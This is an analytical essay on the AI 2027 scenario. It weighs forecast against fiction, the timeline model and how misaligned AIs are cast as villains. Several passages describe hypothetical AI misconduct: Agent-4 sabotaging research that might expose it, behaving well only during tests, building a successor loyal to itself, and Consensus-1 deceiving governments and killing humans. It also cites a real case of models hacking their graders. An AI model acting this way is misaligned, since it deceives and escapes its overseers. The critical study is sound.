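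Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a broader version of the charge in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for products of the imagination that people do not recognise as fiction because they come from science and technology. These fictions make inventions that do not yet exist easier to understand and more desirable, which helps attract investment. He treats AGI as the largest current example. His category describes how ideas about the future gain influence, but it also includes prototypes, technical documents and even phrases such as "cloud computing", so it is too broad to separate a careful forecast from a careless one.

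Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, is more concerned with what the story leaves out than with whether it is fiction. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation for the publication Reboot, she argues that people, including forecasters, make the future by their choices. She thinks a smooth narrative from authors with impressive credentials makes one future look inevitable, even if they say they hope to avoid it. Readers cannot easily find the assumptions the outcome depends on, or the points where someone could have acted differently. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario discouraging.

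Huang also compares *AI 2027* with the war games. Players choose an action and see what it leads to, so they learn how the outcome depends on their choices. Readers of *AI 2027* get a finished sequence, in which most of the other choices are no longer visible. The learning that Kokotajlo describes may therefore go mostly to writers and players rather than readers.

Huang reports that Kokotajlo replied that the team did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have much influence on events. Kokotajlo thought policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default, and he preferred a wide public debate to leaving the matter to a few powerful people. Huang accepted much of this but thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and asked why the team had not waited and published the recommendations with the forecast. The recommendations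 appeared in *AI 2040*, more than a year after *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo takes one form of the objection seriously. He told Sun that AI companies might use the scenario to raise money or to justify cutting corners on safety, and that this sometimes keeps him awake. He expects companies would find other excuses without it, and he thinks the public needs a warning. His reply addresses whether publishing was worth the risk. Huang's complaint about the form still stands, because the scenario could have given the same warning while marking the decisions that mattered.

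### Telling a forecast from a story

Kokotajlo distinguishes his work from fiction by its intent. He says most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, not to represent reality correctly, whereas he and his colleagues tried to guess what would happen. By contrast, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen labelled his 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* as fiction. It describes an AI that escapes from a company's computers and seizes power, and it links to many real machine-learning papers.

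*AI 2027* claims to be a prediction and Gwern's text does not, so intent distinguishes the two as wholes. Intent is less useful for classifying the parts of *AI 2027*, whose authors wanted the slowdown ending to turn out well, chose some details only to be concrete, and asked Alexander to make the prose entertaining. Readers also have to take the authors' word for what they intended. Kokotajlo's word is more credible because he has a record of describing his own guesswork and mistakes, but a good plot can still influence sincere people.

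Many novelists start without knowing the ending, so writing forwards from the present is not enough to make a scenario a forecast. Research is not enough either, as Gwern's links show. *AI 2027* differs more clearly from fiction in having separate quantitative forecasts and a large group of readers who were asked to find implausible events. The AI Futures Project also offered $100 for each error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast. But these methods support some parts of the scenario much better than others. For example, the team used a model to forecast the growth of computing power but predicted Vance's victory by asking around.

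It should also be possible to prove a forecast wrong. The dates and benchmark scores in *AI 2027* can be checked, while Gwern's story takes place in an unspecified year, "20XX". But a date does not turn fiction into a forecast, as the workshop story about 2035 shows. Few people would reject *AI 2027* because one event came a month late, and Huang's interviewer predicted that its authors would respond to such a miss by saying that the general trend still held. Kokotajlo gives the exact sequence an "extremely small" chance of happening, but he expects it to broadly resemble what happens. Readers will have to judge how close the resemblance must be unless the authors say in advance which claims matter most.

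Finally, a text might count as fiction if readers take it as fiction. Readers of *AI 2027* disagreed on this. Marcus read it as a thriller presented as science, and Huang found the later parts too much like science fiction to persuade the general public. The Inference reviewer recommended reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, had found parts of it like science fiction, but she took it more seriously after going back to his 2021 predictions. Gwern's readers can likewise follow his links and treat the story as an argument about real systems.

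How readers interpret the text affects their beliefs, but it cannot show what the authors were doing. Kokotajlo told Sun that some readers think the team is more confident than it is and mistake its best guess for a claim about what will happen. He added that most people seem not to make that mistake, though he cited no survey of readers to support this.

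## How do AI systems become characters?

*AI 2027* identifies most of its people only by their office, such as the President or OpenBrain's chief executive. The most important actor in the plot is software. By autumn 2027, Agent-4 is an agent-character, an AI system that a scenario names and treats as one continuing actor with aims. The earlier models are much less like characters, and the wording used for the models changes over the course of the scenario.

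### The wording from Agent-1 to Agent-4

Kokotajlo and colleagues introduce Agent-1 in the late 2025 part of their scenario, with a short account of how companies train such models. They write that a network early in training has "reflexes" more than "goals", and that later training gives it a basic personality and "drives". They put even the verb "learns" in quotation marks. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland invite readers who doubt that AIs understand anything to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands".

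In January 2027, the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to "survive" and "replicate" on its own if it somehow escaped from the company. The tests measure whether the model can do this, not whether it would "want" to. AI 2027 drops most of these quotation marks when it describes Agent-3, which tells white lies and tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain. But the company's researchers still disagree about whether Agent-3 is trying to follow instructions or to earn reinforcement, and they suspect that the idea of "true goals" is far too simple.

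The largest change comes with Agent-4 in September. OpenBrain's staff begin to say "Agent-4 thinks that", meaning all the copies together, and Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that they will mostly talk this way from then on. The main text warns of "the risk of anthropomorphizing" before saying that Agent-4 "likes succeeding at tasks". The race ending omits the warning and describes Agent-4's thoughts much as a novelist would describe a person's. Agent-4 "confronts some hard decisions" and thinks about how much it could learn if it directed the whole world's scientific and industrial resources.

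Marcus lists a shift from fairly neutral language to emotional, anthropomorphic language among the scenario's literary tricks, though he mentions it only briefly and gives no examples. He is right about the direction, but the early language is less neutral than he suggests. Agent-1 already resembles "a scatterbrained employee", flatters researchers, and in a few staged tests "lies" to hide that it has failed at a task. The clearer change is in the scope of what the mental verbs describe, from Agent-1 lying about one task to Agent-4 having a plan that spans months and thousands of tasks.

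If an AI did develop from reflexes to long-term plans, an accurate description of it would change in the same way, so whether the shift in wording is justified depends on how likely that development is. The text also announces the change, but defends it only in a footnote, which many readers will miss. Separately, researchers at New York University have tested whether anthropomorphic wording affects what readers believe.

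### What the name refers to

A writer can use a name such as Agent-4 to label a software version, help readers follow events, or claim that many copies of the software share stable aims.

The numbers in *AI 2027* match roles in the plot more closely than they match software versions. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights (the values inside the network that training adjusts) every day without renaming it, while Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and gets a new number after more training. In the plot, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile and helps to expose its successor, Agent-4 schemes against the company, and Agent-5 works for Agent-4. In the race ending, Agent-4 remains a character after its software is replaced. Consensus-1 has replaced the older American systems by 2035, yet Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the Earth of that year as Agent-4's idea of utopia.

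A single name also makes the story readable, since readers couldn't follow 300,000 copies doing separate jobs. Historians use the same shorthand when they write that "Britain declared war."

Neither of these uses predicts anything. If AI 2027 had used "the September models" instead of "Agent-4", the story would be clumsier but its forecast would be the same. The claim that the copies share aims is a prediction, and the plot could fail without it. About 250 people belong to the secret group that knows what Agent-2 can do. Several of them are spies, and a human whistleblower later gives the safety team's memo to the press. No copy of Agent-4 ever voluntarily confesses to the humans, but one might if even a few of the 300,000 had different aims.

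Researchers could test this claim on a real system by separating the copies and comparing their answers. OpenBrain does this in the slowdown ending and finds contradictions, which show that the copies' lies had depended on coordination as well as shared aims.

### Would the copies share aims?

Kokotajlo and Lifland justify the single name by arguing that the Agent-4 collective is "much more homogenous than any human organization" and has far fewer internal factions. The scenario and its supplement contain several reasons to expect this. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they start with the same aims from training, whatever those are. OpenBrain also trains them on research problems where each copy must work with a thousand others and all of them score higher for more impressive results. Kokotajlo (2025) also describes a shared memory in *AI Goals Forecast*, the supplement on what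 AIs might want. Copies of Agent-3 store their thoughts in a common database as long lists of numbers, which other copies can read but humans cannot.

The footnote's own example complicates the claim, because Agent-4 tries to preserve itself and gain influence only as a collective. An individual copy does not care whether someone shuts it down, since that happens all the time in ordinary research and resisting would get in the way.

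Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the collective seeks influence for much the same reasons as companies and bureaucracies do. Influence helps it achieve its other goals, and organisations that do not seek influence lose out to rivals that do. They add that medium-sized subdivisions of the collective behave this way too. But departments in human bureaucracies compete with each other for money and staff. Subdivisions of Agent-4 might likewise compete for computing power, and one might even report another to the humans. A defender of the scenario could reasonably answer that departments compete partly because their employees have their own careers, which identical copies do not. But that answer relies on the copies' common training, and the comparison with bureaucracies alone is a reason to expect factions.

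Time is another difficulty. Because the copies think so fast, the Agent-4 collective goes through about a decade of "history" in two months, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect ideas to spread and mutate within it. They give the Agent-5 collective about a century of history by mid-2028, long enough for institutions to fall and new ideologies to form. Human groups with that much history tend to split. Shared memory might keep the copies in agreement as their ideas change, but Kokotajlo and Lifland offer less argument for this than for the change in ideas.

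### Which aims?

Even if the copies agree, a forecaster still has to specify their goals. Kokotajlo considers six possibilities for an AI at Agent-3's level and gives reasons for and against each.

| What the AI might want | Reason to expect it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| To follow the written Spec | The Spec may feature prominently in training | Training may reward an AI for seeming honest instead of being honest |
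| To do what its developers intended | It can understand their intentions | It may not adopt them, and developers disagree |
| To follow a distorted version of either | Helpfulness is easier to train than honesty | A misaligned AI may not think in terms of the Spec at all |
| To earn reward | Training may favour "try to get rewarded" over every other strategy | People and organisations rarely turn out this way |
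| Things that went with reward in training, or that help with most goals, such as knowledge and power | Many such aims would score well, and AI experiments and human evolution give some evidence for them | The intended goals would score well too |
| Something else, such as an ideology | Most possible goals are in this group | It is hard to explain why an AI would develop any particular one |

An AI could also combine these goals. It might balance two of them in every situation, or pursue different goals under different conditions.

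For the story, the team chose to have the model pursue things that help with most goals. Training first teaches the model to gather information and resources so that it can be a better assistant. Reasoning back to that purpose each time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the step. The model then keeps seeking information and resources for their own sake.

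In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, Lifland said that the team wrote out the hypotheses because they did not know what goals the AI would have, then generally put the one they thought most likely into the story. Speaking from memory, he guessed that they had given it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. On those figures, the story has at least an 80% chance of being wrong about Agent-4's goals, even if it is right about everything else.

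Lifland argues that any exact goal would be unlikely, and that the team tried to get the more important points right, including whether the AI would be misaligned at all. This defence works for events that many different goals would lead to. For example, an AI pursuing reward and one pursuing knowledge could both have reason to hide their failures. The defence works less well for human extinction. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent, in which case it might leave them alive.

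A commenter on *What goals will AIs have*, a LessWrong post that lists hypotheses, doubted that anyone could choose between them without knowing more about how the AI works and how its developers train it. If the commenter is right, even estimates like 10% or 20% are more precise than the evidence allows. The commenter still welcomed the attempt and thought the field lacked this kind of specific work most. A story has to give its AI character a particular goal, though a supplement can list six possibilities without choosing one.

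### Scenarios with and without an AI character

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, has no equivalent of Agent-4. Only people and companies make plans in it. Its chatbots are products, so he could describe their effect on public debate without deciding whether they shared any aims. He left the chapter on takeover unfinished. He did not attribute this to the lack of an AI character, but it is difficult to narrate a takeover without saying who or what is taking over.

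In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats future AI systems mainly as a workforce of automated researchers. His argument that they would speed up AI research depends on how many there are and how fast they work, and would hold even if they wanted nothing beyond finishing their tasks. He discusses loss of control as a risk but does not follow one system through the steps that might lead to it.

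The Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows one named AI from its developers' computers to human extinction. This lets Yudkowsky and Soares show how each step could make the next one possible. Focusing on one AI leaves less room to consider what would happen if several AIs, or copies of the same one, disagreed. Sable is only an illustration, so a wrong guess about its motives would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case less than a wrong guess about Agent-4 would weaken that of Kokotajlo and colleagues.

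*AI 2027* can also be read as having hardly any characters. Stapledon's *Last and First Men* also has few individuals, and its numbered human species, from the First Men to the Eighteenth, succeed one another much as the agents do. Kokotajlo and colleagues often compare their AIs to organisations instead of people. They call the copies a corporation within a corporation, and compare Agent-4 to a company trying to gain control of its regulator. On this reading, "Agent-4 wants" is no more novelistic than "Rome wanted", since both phrases attribute aims to a group.

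This describes most of the text well, but it is a weaker fit for the race ending, where readers learn Agent-4's thoughts and a footnote compares it to an adult who has left their childhood religion. Evidence of shared aims is also still needed. A historian who writes that Rome wanted something, for example, can look for records of Romans who disagreed.

### Predicting behaviour from aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended describing machines in terms of their aims. When people take what he called the intentional stance, they treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when they expect it to protect its queen, since working through its code would take far too long. Dennett considered such descriptions legitimate when they predict behaviour reliably,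 even if no one has settled whether the machine is conscious.

The footnote about "behaves as if it understands" is close to this view. Kokotajlo and colleagues also argue that because developers cannot find a model's goals by reading its code, they have to do "something like psychology", watching what the model does and forming theories about why.

Marcus objects that no existing language model has developed a personality or drives "in any deep sense whatsoever". Dennett would ask instead whether talk of drives helps predict what the models do, and sometimes it does. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a training run at OpenAI in which models cheated the grading system to get higher scores. Researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. An observer who assumed the models were trying to score well would have predicted the cheating better than one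 who assumed they were trying to do the task properly. But the example comes from one training run, and Agent-4's aims must stay stable across many kinds of work.

An AI's aims also leave much of its behaviour undetermined. In the story, Agent-4 wants to keep growing and knows that the company is watching it, so it works hard, sabotages only the research that might expose it or lead to its replacement, and waits for the chance to design its successor. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is more likely than an escape from the datacenter, but they give three reasons why an AI in Agent-4's position might still try to escape. It might find its successor hard to align. A company in a race might respond to an escape hastily and ineffectively. Copies outside the datacenter could also act without human approval.

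A chess player also knows what the computer is trying to do, because the rules define winning and people have watched such programs play. Nobody has watched Agent-4, and "AI 2027" bases its aims on reasoning about how training would work. The intentional stance can therefore justify describing Agent-4 as having aims, but it doesn't make the guess about what those aims are any more likely to be right.

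## Why do events move so fast and hinge on single decisions?

### The timetable

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, covers mid-2025 to the end of 2026 in five chapters, then gives each month of 2027 its own chapter. Agent-4, one of the scenario's AI systems, first appears in September 2027 and has built its own successor by November. Events in the rest of that year move almost as quickly.

The table follows the race ending. The last column gives the research multiplier, the scenario's measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

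| Date | Event | Time since previous row | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's research | – | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-2 | About a year | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers | 2 months | 4 |
| June 2027 | AIs do most of OpenBrain's research | 3 months | 10 |
| August 2027 | The White House realises that an intelligence explosion is under way | 2 months | 25 |
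| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms human researchers, and Agent-3 finds signs of sabotage | 1 month | 50 |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo, and the committee votes | 1 month | Not given |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 | 1 month | Not given |
| December 2027 | AI far surpasses people at every cognitive task | 1 month | Not given |
| 2029 | The United States and China adopt Consensus-1 | More than a year | Not given |
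| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly all humans | About a year | Not given |

The gaps shrink from a year to a month, then widen again once superintelligence exists. The last two and a half years are the slowest part since 2026, whereas a thriller would normally speed up towards its ending. They are slow because the AIs have to build factories and robots, and because Consensus-1 would rather wait than risk failure. Only software research and the politics around it move at extreme speed.

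### The progress multiplier

The technical reason for this speed is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which compares how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms with how fast it would without AI. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, as well as the thinking and programming.

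In June 2027 the multiplier is 10, so one calendar month contains ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress, which Kokotajlo and colleagues round up to about a year. Overall AI progress speeds up less because better algorithms account for only about half of it. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. The average of the two rates is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5, so June contains about five and a half months of ordinary AI progress. By September the multiplier is 50, and OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week.

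If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one, the first nine months of 2027 contain 113 months (more than nine years) of ordinary algorithmic progress, two thirds of it in August and September. The reviewer for Inference Magazine expected a multiplier of at most 3 from automated programmers. If that multiplier stayed constant, the same progress would take more than three years.

The multiplier grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which Kokotajlo and colleagues treat as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because programming is one part of research and experiments still need scarce computing power. They assume the multiplier can exceed about 25 only if AIs also become better than any human at choosing which experiments to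 run. They call these figures highly uncertain.

Fast research also runs out of discoveries sooner. Suppose the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year, and AI then makes research progress 100 times as fast. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached the limits of what is possible after five or ten years, the AIs would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

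### Speed from the model and speed from the plot

Kokotajlo and colleagues dated the main milestones after Agent-3 by estimating how long people would need to reach each one without AI, then shortening that time to allow for the expected speed-up from AI. In the story, it takes three months to get from an AI that can replace the best human researchers to one that is vastly better than they are. At a constant 50-fold speed-up, three months would cover twelve and a half years of unaided human work. At a 10-fold speed-up, the same step would take 15 months.

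The rapid succession of AI systems therefore follows from the model's assumptions, but the political timetable does not. October 2027 is the clearest case of dramatic compression, which means fitting events into less time, or fewer steps, than they might take in reality. That month, a newspaper publishes the leaked memo, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders hold summits. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and backs down after employees protest. A new committee forms, hears both sides and votes.

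Some of this haste is plausible. Frightened officials can act within days, and China has an obvious reason to steal Agent-2 as soon as it becomes valuable. Kokotajlo and colleagues also keep some institutions slow. Military procurement delays the use of OpenBrain's systems in 2026, and new medicines still wait for government approval in 2028. But no multiplier implies that the discovery, the leak and the vote happen within two months.

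The scenario's politics depend on how fast research moves. At a fifth of the speed, the slow end of the team's range, the events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031, with a presidential election near the middle. Congress would have time to pass laws, and rival companies could catch up. At five times the speed, the same events would take about ten weeks, and perhaps no committee would meet before they ended.

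### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

Marcus complains that the story never explains how anyone could build these systems, and he compares the breakthroughs behind Agent-3 to the invented technology in *Star Trek*. But the story explains some agents in much more detail than others.

In "AI 2027", OpenBrain builds Agent-2 by scaling up methods that companies already use. It generates and filters synthetic data and pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the cost of the recordings at $4 billion a year, for 20,000 workers at $100 an hour.

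Agent-3 depends on two ideas with real precedents. The first is "neuralese", which lets a model reason without writing its thoughts as text. A model that reasons in text must pass its conclusions forward in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). With neuralese, the model would instead feed its internal vectors, lists of several thousand numbers, back into its earlier layers, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. Hao and colleagues at Meta built a version of neuralese in 2024.

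The second idea is iterated distillation and amplification. Developers use extra computing power to get better answers from a model, perhaps by running many copies and keeping the best result. They then train a new model to give equally good answers with less computing power, and repeat the process. The Go program AlphaGo became superhuman this way.

Marcus is wrong to treat these ideas as empty jargon, but he has good reason to doubt the timing. Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models. They thought this was because it made training less efficient, and predicted that better techniques would make it worth using by April 2027. The method behind AlphaGo had worked mainly where a computer could check the answers, but the story depends on it working on tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

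Kokotajlo and colleagues explain Agent-4 the least. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, and that Agent-4 needs 4,000 times as many, or 4 × 10²⁷, to reach human performance. These figures help to show that OpenBrain has enough chips to train Agent-4, but not how Agent-3 designed it. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the design only to "substantial algorithmic strides". Marcus's criticism is strongest at this step, on which the rest of the plot depends.

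### Which dates depended on the timelines model

The March 2027 date for Agent-3 comes instead from a forecast based on measured AI progress. METR, which tests AI capabilities, found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months since. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated that if the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. Their timelines model combined this trend with estimates of how far METR's tasks differ from real work.

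A physicist who writes as titotal criticized the accelerating trend in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In that version of the model, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6, and an infinite number of doublings takes only 40 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length by a fixed date, almost regardless of where it starts. Titotal thought the team gave too little reason for choosing this curve.

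Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted some mistakes and paid titotal a bounty, but still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. In the comments on the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast gave weight to both ordinary exponential growth and the accelerating version.

The dispute affects dates from March 2027 onward. The forecasts for later milestones assume that a superhuman programmer arrives that month. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that a later arrival would also lengthen the gaps that follow, because if the first milestone proved hard to reach, the next ones would probably be harder than they had thought. Titotal's criticism matters much less for the events of 2025 and 2026, which rest mostly on simpler trends.

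### The committee's decision

A turning point is a single event or decision on which a story's outcome depends. In *AI 2027* it is the October vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers want to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system. Their evidence includes the sabotage experiment and readings from interpretability probes, which detect what a model is processing. The readings suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover even when its work does not call for it, but such probes often give false alarms. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

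The research multiplier makes this choice much harder. At OpenBrain's September pace, its two-month lead over DeepCent equals 100 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 3, the lead would equal six months, and the committee would have less to lose by waiting.

Both endings begin with a 6–4 vote, so two people changing sides would turn one into the other. This is easy to follow, but it merges the question of whether people slow down with whether slowing down works. In the race ending, the committee continues and the safety fixes fail. In the slowdown ending, it stops, and by January 2028 the researchers produce an aligned system that roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October.

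Two other combinations are missing, since the committee might continue and find that the quick fixes were good enough, or slow down and still fail to align the next system. The difficulty of the technical problem matters at least as much as the vote, but readers who see only the two published endings could easily conclude that everything depends on the vote.

The full text also contains decisions beyond the one that separates its two endings. In November of the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and the President refuses. Kokotajlo and colleagues place people's last plausible chance to keep control in December, two months after the vote. The slowdown ending requires the government to take over most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals, and it requires a treaty with China. A different choice at any of these points could have led to another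 ending.

There is a good case that a few people really would make such decisions. In AI 2027, roughly 250 people secretly know what Agent-2 can do, and only ten of them are on OpenBrain's alignment team. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, divided or poorly informed to stop the company. OpenAI's founders had similar worries. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against creating a structure that would let one person become a dictator through AGI, in an email that became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

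The scenario depends on secrecy and on one company having a clear lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. If several companies had equally good systems, one committee could stop only one company.

### Too smooth a story

*Thoughts on AI 2027* disputes the idea of a clear leader. The essay is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, but gives only its author's opinions. The author expects the top companies to stay close together because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results. Companies also need to release strong models to attract staff and investors, which makes a long period of secrecy less likely.

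The essay's main objection is that too little goes wrong in the scenario. Over 30 months, a tariff on chips, a terrorist attack or a war over Taiwan could interrupt AI development. So could the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. The scenario instead moves from each plausible step to the next without such interruptions. Psychologists call this mistake the planning fallacy, and people who plan building work this way usually finish late. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed things up, but delays can be much larger, because a step that should take a month can run a year late but can't finish more than a month early.

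Kokotajlo and colleagues leave room for a crisis in their scenario, but it never affects the plot. In February 2027, AI rises to second place on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is happening at the time. A footnote suggests a new war in the Middle East as one example.

Adding a particular war or scandal would make the scenario more like real history in general, but less likely to match what happens, since any one such event is improbable. The MIRI essay accepts this and considers the smooth story more likely than any other single story, yet it puts the median date for a loss of human control at about 2030 or 2031. A forecaster can allow for unnamed shocks by giving a range of dates, but someone telling a single story has to choose a particular shock or leave it out.

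The essay also casts doubt on chapters such as "China Wakes Up", in which a government changes its mind in a few months. Opinion tends to shift gradually, and even the release of ChatGPT convinced most people only that AI was probably important. But the MIRI essay is no more hopeful than the scenario. It describes only the race ending as realistic, because the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

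### Reading the present from an assumed ending

Scenarios may also omit unrelated events because, in this genre, events are relevant only if they affect the outcome of AI. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes this argument in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*. He writes that people who expect the Singularity, a sudden transformation of human history by AI, tend to assume that either the machines will master us or we will master them. They then interpret the present only in terms of that future, so today's problems matter only if they make one outcome more likely. He calls *AI 2027* "a fine example of the genre".

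His description fits the finished story better than the way it was written, since AI 2027 says it was worked out forwards, with no particular ending in mind. In the story, job losses matter mainly because they turn the public against OpenBrain, and Taiwan matters mainly because it makes chips. The 2028 election raises the question of whether both candidates may use a superintelligent adviser. Selecting events this way is reasonable if AI is about to transform the world, just as a historian of an epidemic might mention trade mostly where ships carried the disease.

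Farrell replies that nobody can know what is coming. He thinks we cannot make even the hedged predictions about AI that we make about things we understand well, and he calls thought experiments "moderately disciplined guesswork". His objection goes too far for the scenario's early chapters, where a forecaster can extend a trend in test scores and check the result a year later. It is much more convincing for the period after Agent-4 appears. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

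His larger concern is that when policymakers treat one set of guesses as settled, they stop debating other possible futures and the choices that might lead to them. He still wants people to imagine the future, and he agreed to judge a prize for short fiction about democratic futures.

### Slower stories

Scenario writers can vary speed and concentration of power separately, as CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* does. Readers can then see which events depend on speed and which depend on who is in control.

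*AI 2040* is comparatively slow, but economic growth still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plot also depends on a single agreement between the United States and China.

In one short story, written as a contrast to the usual takeover scenarios, AI destroys civilisation without becoming cleverer than people. A corporation buys an architecture firm and replaces almost all the architects with a chatbot, which designs buildings that are hot, mouldy and inaccessible by wheelchair. Investors cover the losses because they expect the technology to improve. Other industries do the same, and the companies and their political allies say the experts who object are protecting their jobs. In the end, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.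 The war is a climax, but society had already lost most of its experts long before it, through thousands of decisions that were profitable for the people who made them. The writer thinks this particular story is very unlikely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that people could permanently lose control without a sudden jump in AI capability and without any AI plotting against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that incentive weakens as AI takes over these roles. Companies that keep people in charge may lose business to companies that do not, and a state that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to listen to its citizens.

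*AI 2027* includes some of this process. By 2029 in the race ending, leaders and managers only go through the motions of their jobs. In the slowdown ending, people realise that governments will soon depend on AI companies for almost all their revenue. In both endings the change follows an intelligence explosion, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a change could happen without one.

A slow scenario is harder to test because it has few dated events, and its author can always say that the process is not finished. Its remedies are also different. Shutting down Agent-4 might prevent the takeover in *AI 2027*, but it would not stop companies from replacing their workers or officials from handing their decisions to a chatbot.

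## Is misaligned AI written as a villain?

*AI 2027* has two culprits, the AIs Agent-4 and Consensus-1, which fill the role of a thriller's villain. A scenario in which people lose control through thousands of profitable decisions has no particular culprit.

A reader can check a text for five features of a villain. Hostile intent means that the character wants people to suffer or die, and does not merely accept their deaths as a side effect. Concealment means that it hides its aims from the people it deals with. A plan is a series of steps towards a later goal. Betrayal means that it turns on people who trusted it. Many villains are also exposed, which means that other characters find out what they have been doing.

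### Agent-4 beside older machines

The table compares the two systems from Kokotajlo and colleagues with three from earlier fiction. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, mass-produced robots exterminate humanity. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL, the computer that runs the spacecraft, kills most of the crew. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear weapons to a computer, which discovers a Soviet counterpart and joins forces with it. The comparisons are this report's own. All of these stories are about an uprising, the fear that Cave and Dihal pair with the hope of dominance, so the theme alone does not distinguish them.

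| Feature | Agent-4 | Consensus-1 | Robots in *R.U.R.* | HAL | Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | No, it is indifferent to people | No, people are in its way | Yes | No, it protects the mission and itself | No, it claims to serve humanity |
| Concealment | Yes | Yes | Little, they publish a call to kill mankind | Yes | Little, it announces its demands |
| Plan | To build a successor loyal to itself | To wait until it is sure of winning | To revolt | To kill the crew before they disconnect it | To rule |
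| Betrayal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure | Yes, on ambiguous evidence | Not before the killing | They declare themselves | Yes, after a mistaken fault report | It declares itself |

Neither Agent-4 nor Consensus-1, the misaligned systems in *AI 2027*, has hostile intent. Agent-4 cares about what people want roughly as much as most people care about what insects want. By contrast, one of Čapek's robots says it wants to be master over people. But the wording of the race ending in *AI 2027* suggests ill will towards people. It describes the treaty that creates Consensus-1 as "all a sham" and the system as waiting a long time "before its betrayal".

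HAL is the closest match for Agent-4. In both stories, suspicion starts with a technical oddity. HAL reports a fault that the crew cannot find, and Agent-4 does better on some tasks when someone adds noise to it. People then discuss switching the machine off. HAL responds by killing them, while Agent-4 keeps working but more carefully.

Consensus-1 has more in common with Colossus, since both come from an alliance between the machines of two rival powers. But Colossus rules by open threat while humans conspire against it in secret, whereas Consensus-1 does the plotting itself and takes over with the consent of both governments, which believe it will serve them. Kokotajlo and colleagues also give the alliance a practical reason, since neither AI wants to fight the other. They could have reached this plot without having seen the film.

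Four of the five features also occur in ordinary corporate fraud. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The company had a plan, hid it, betrayed its customers' trust and was exposed in 2015, but it need not have wanted to harm anyone. Agent-4 also recognises tests, because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaves well during them. Concealment and betrayal are therefore weak evidence that a writer has borrowed from fiction. Malice, which *AI 2027* lacks, would be stronger evidence.

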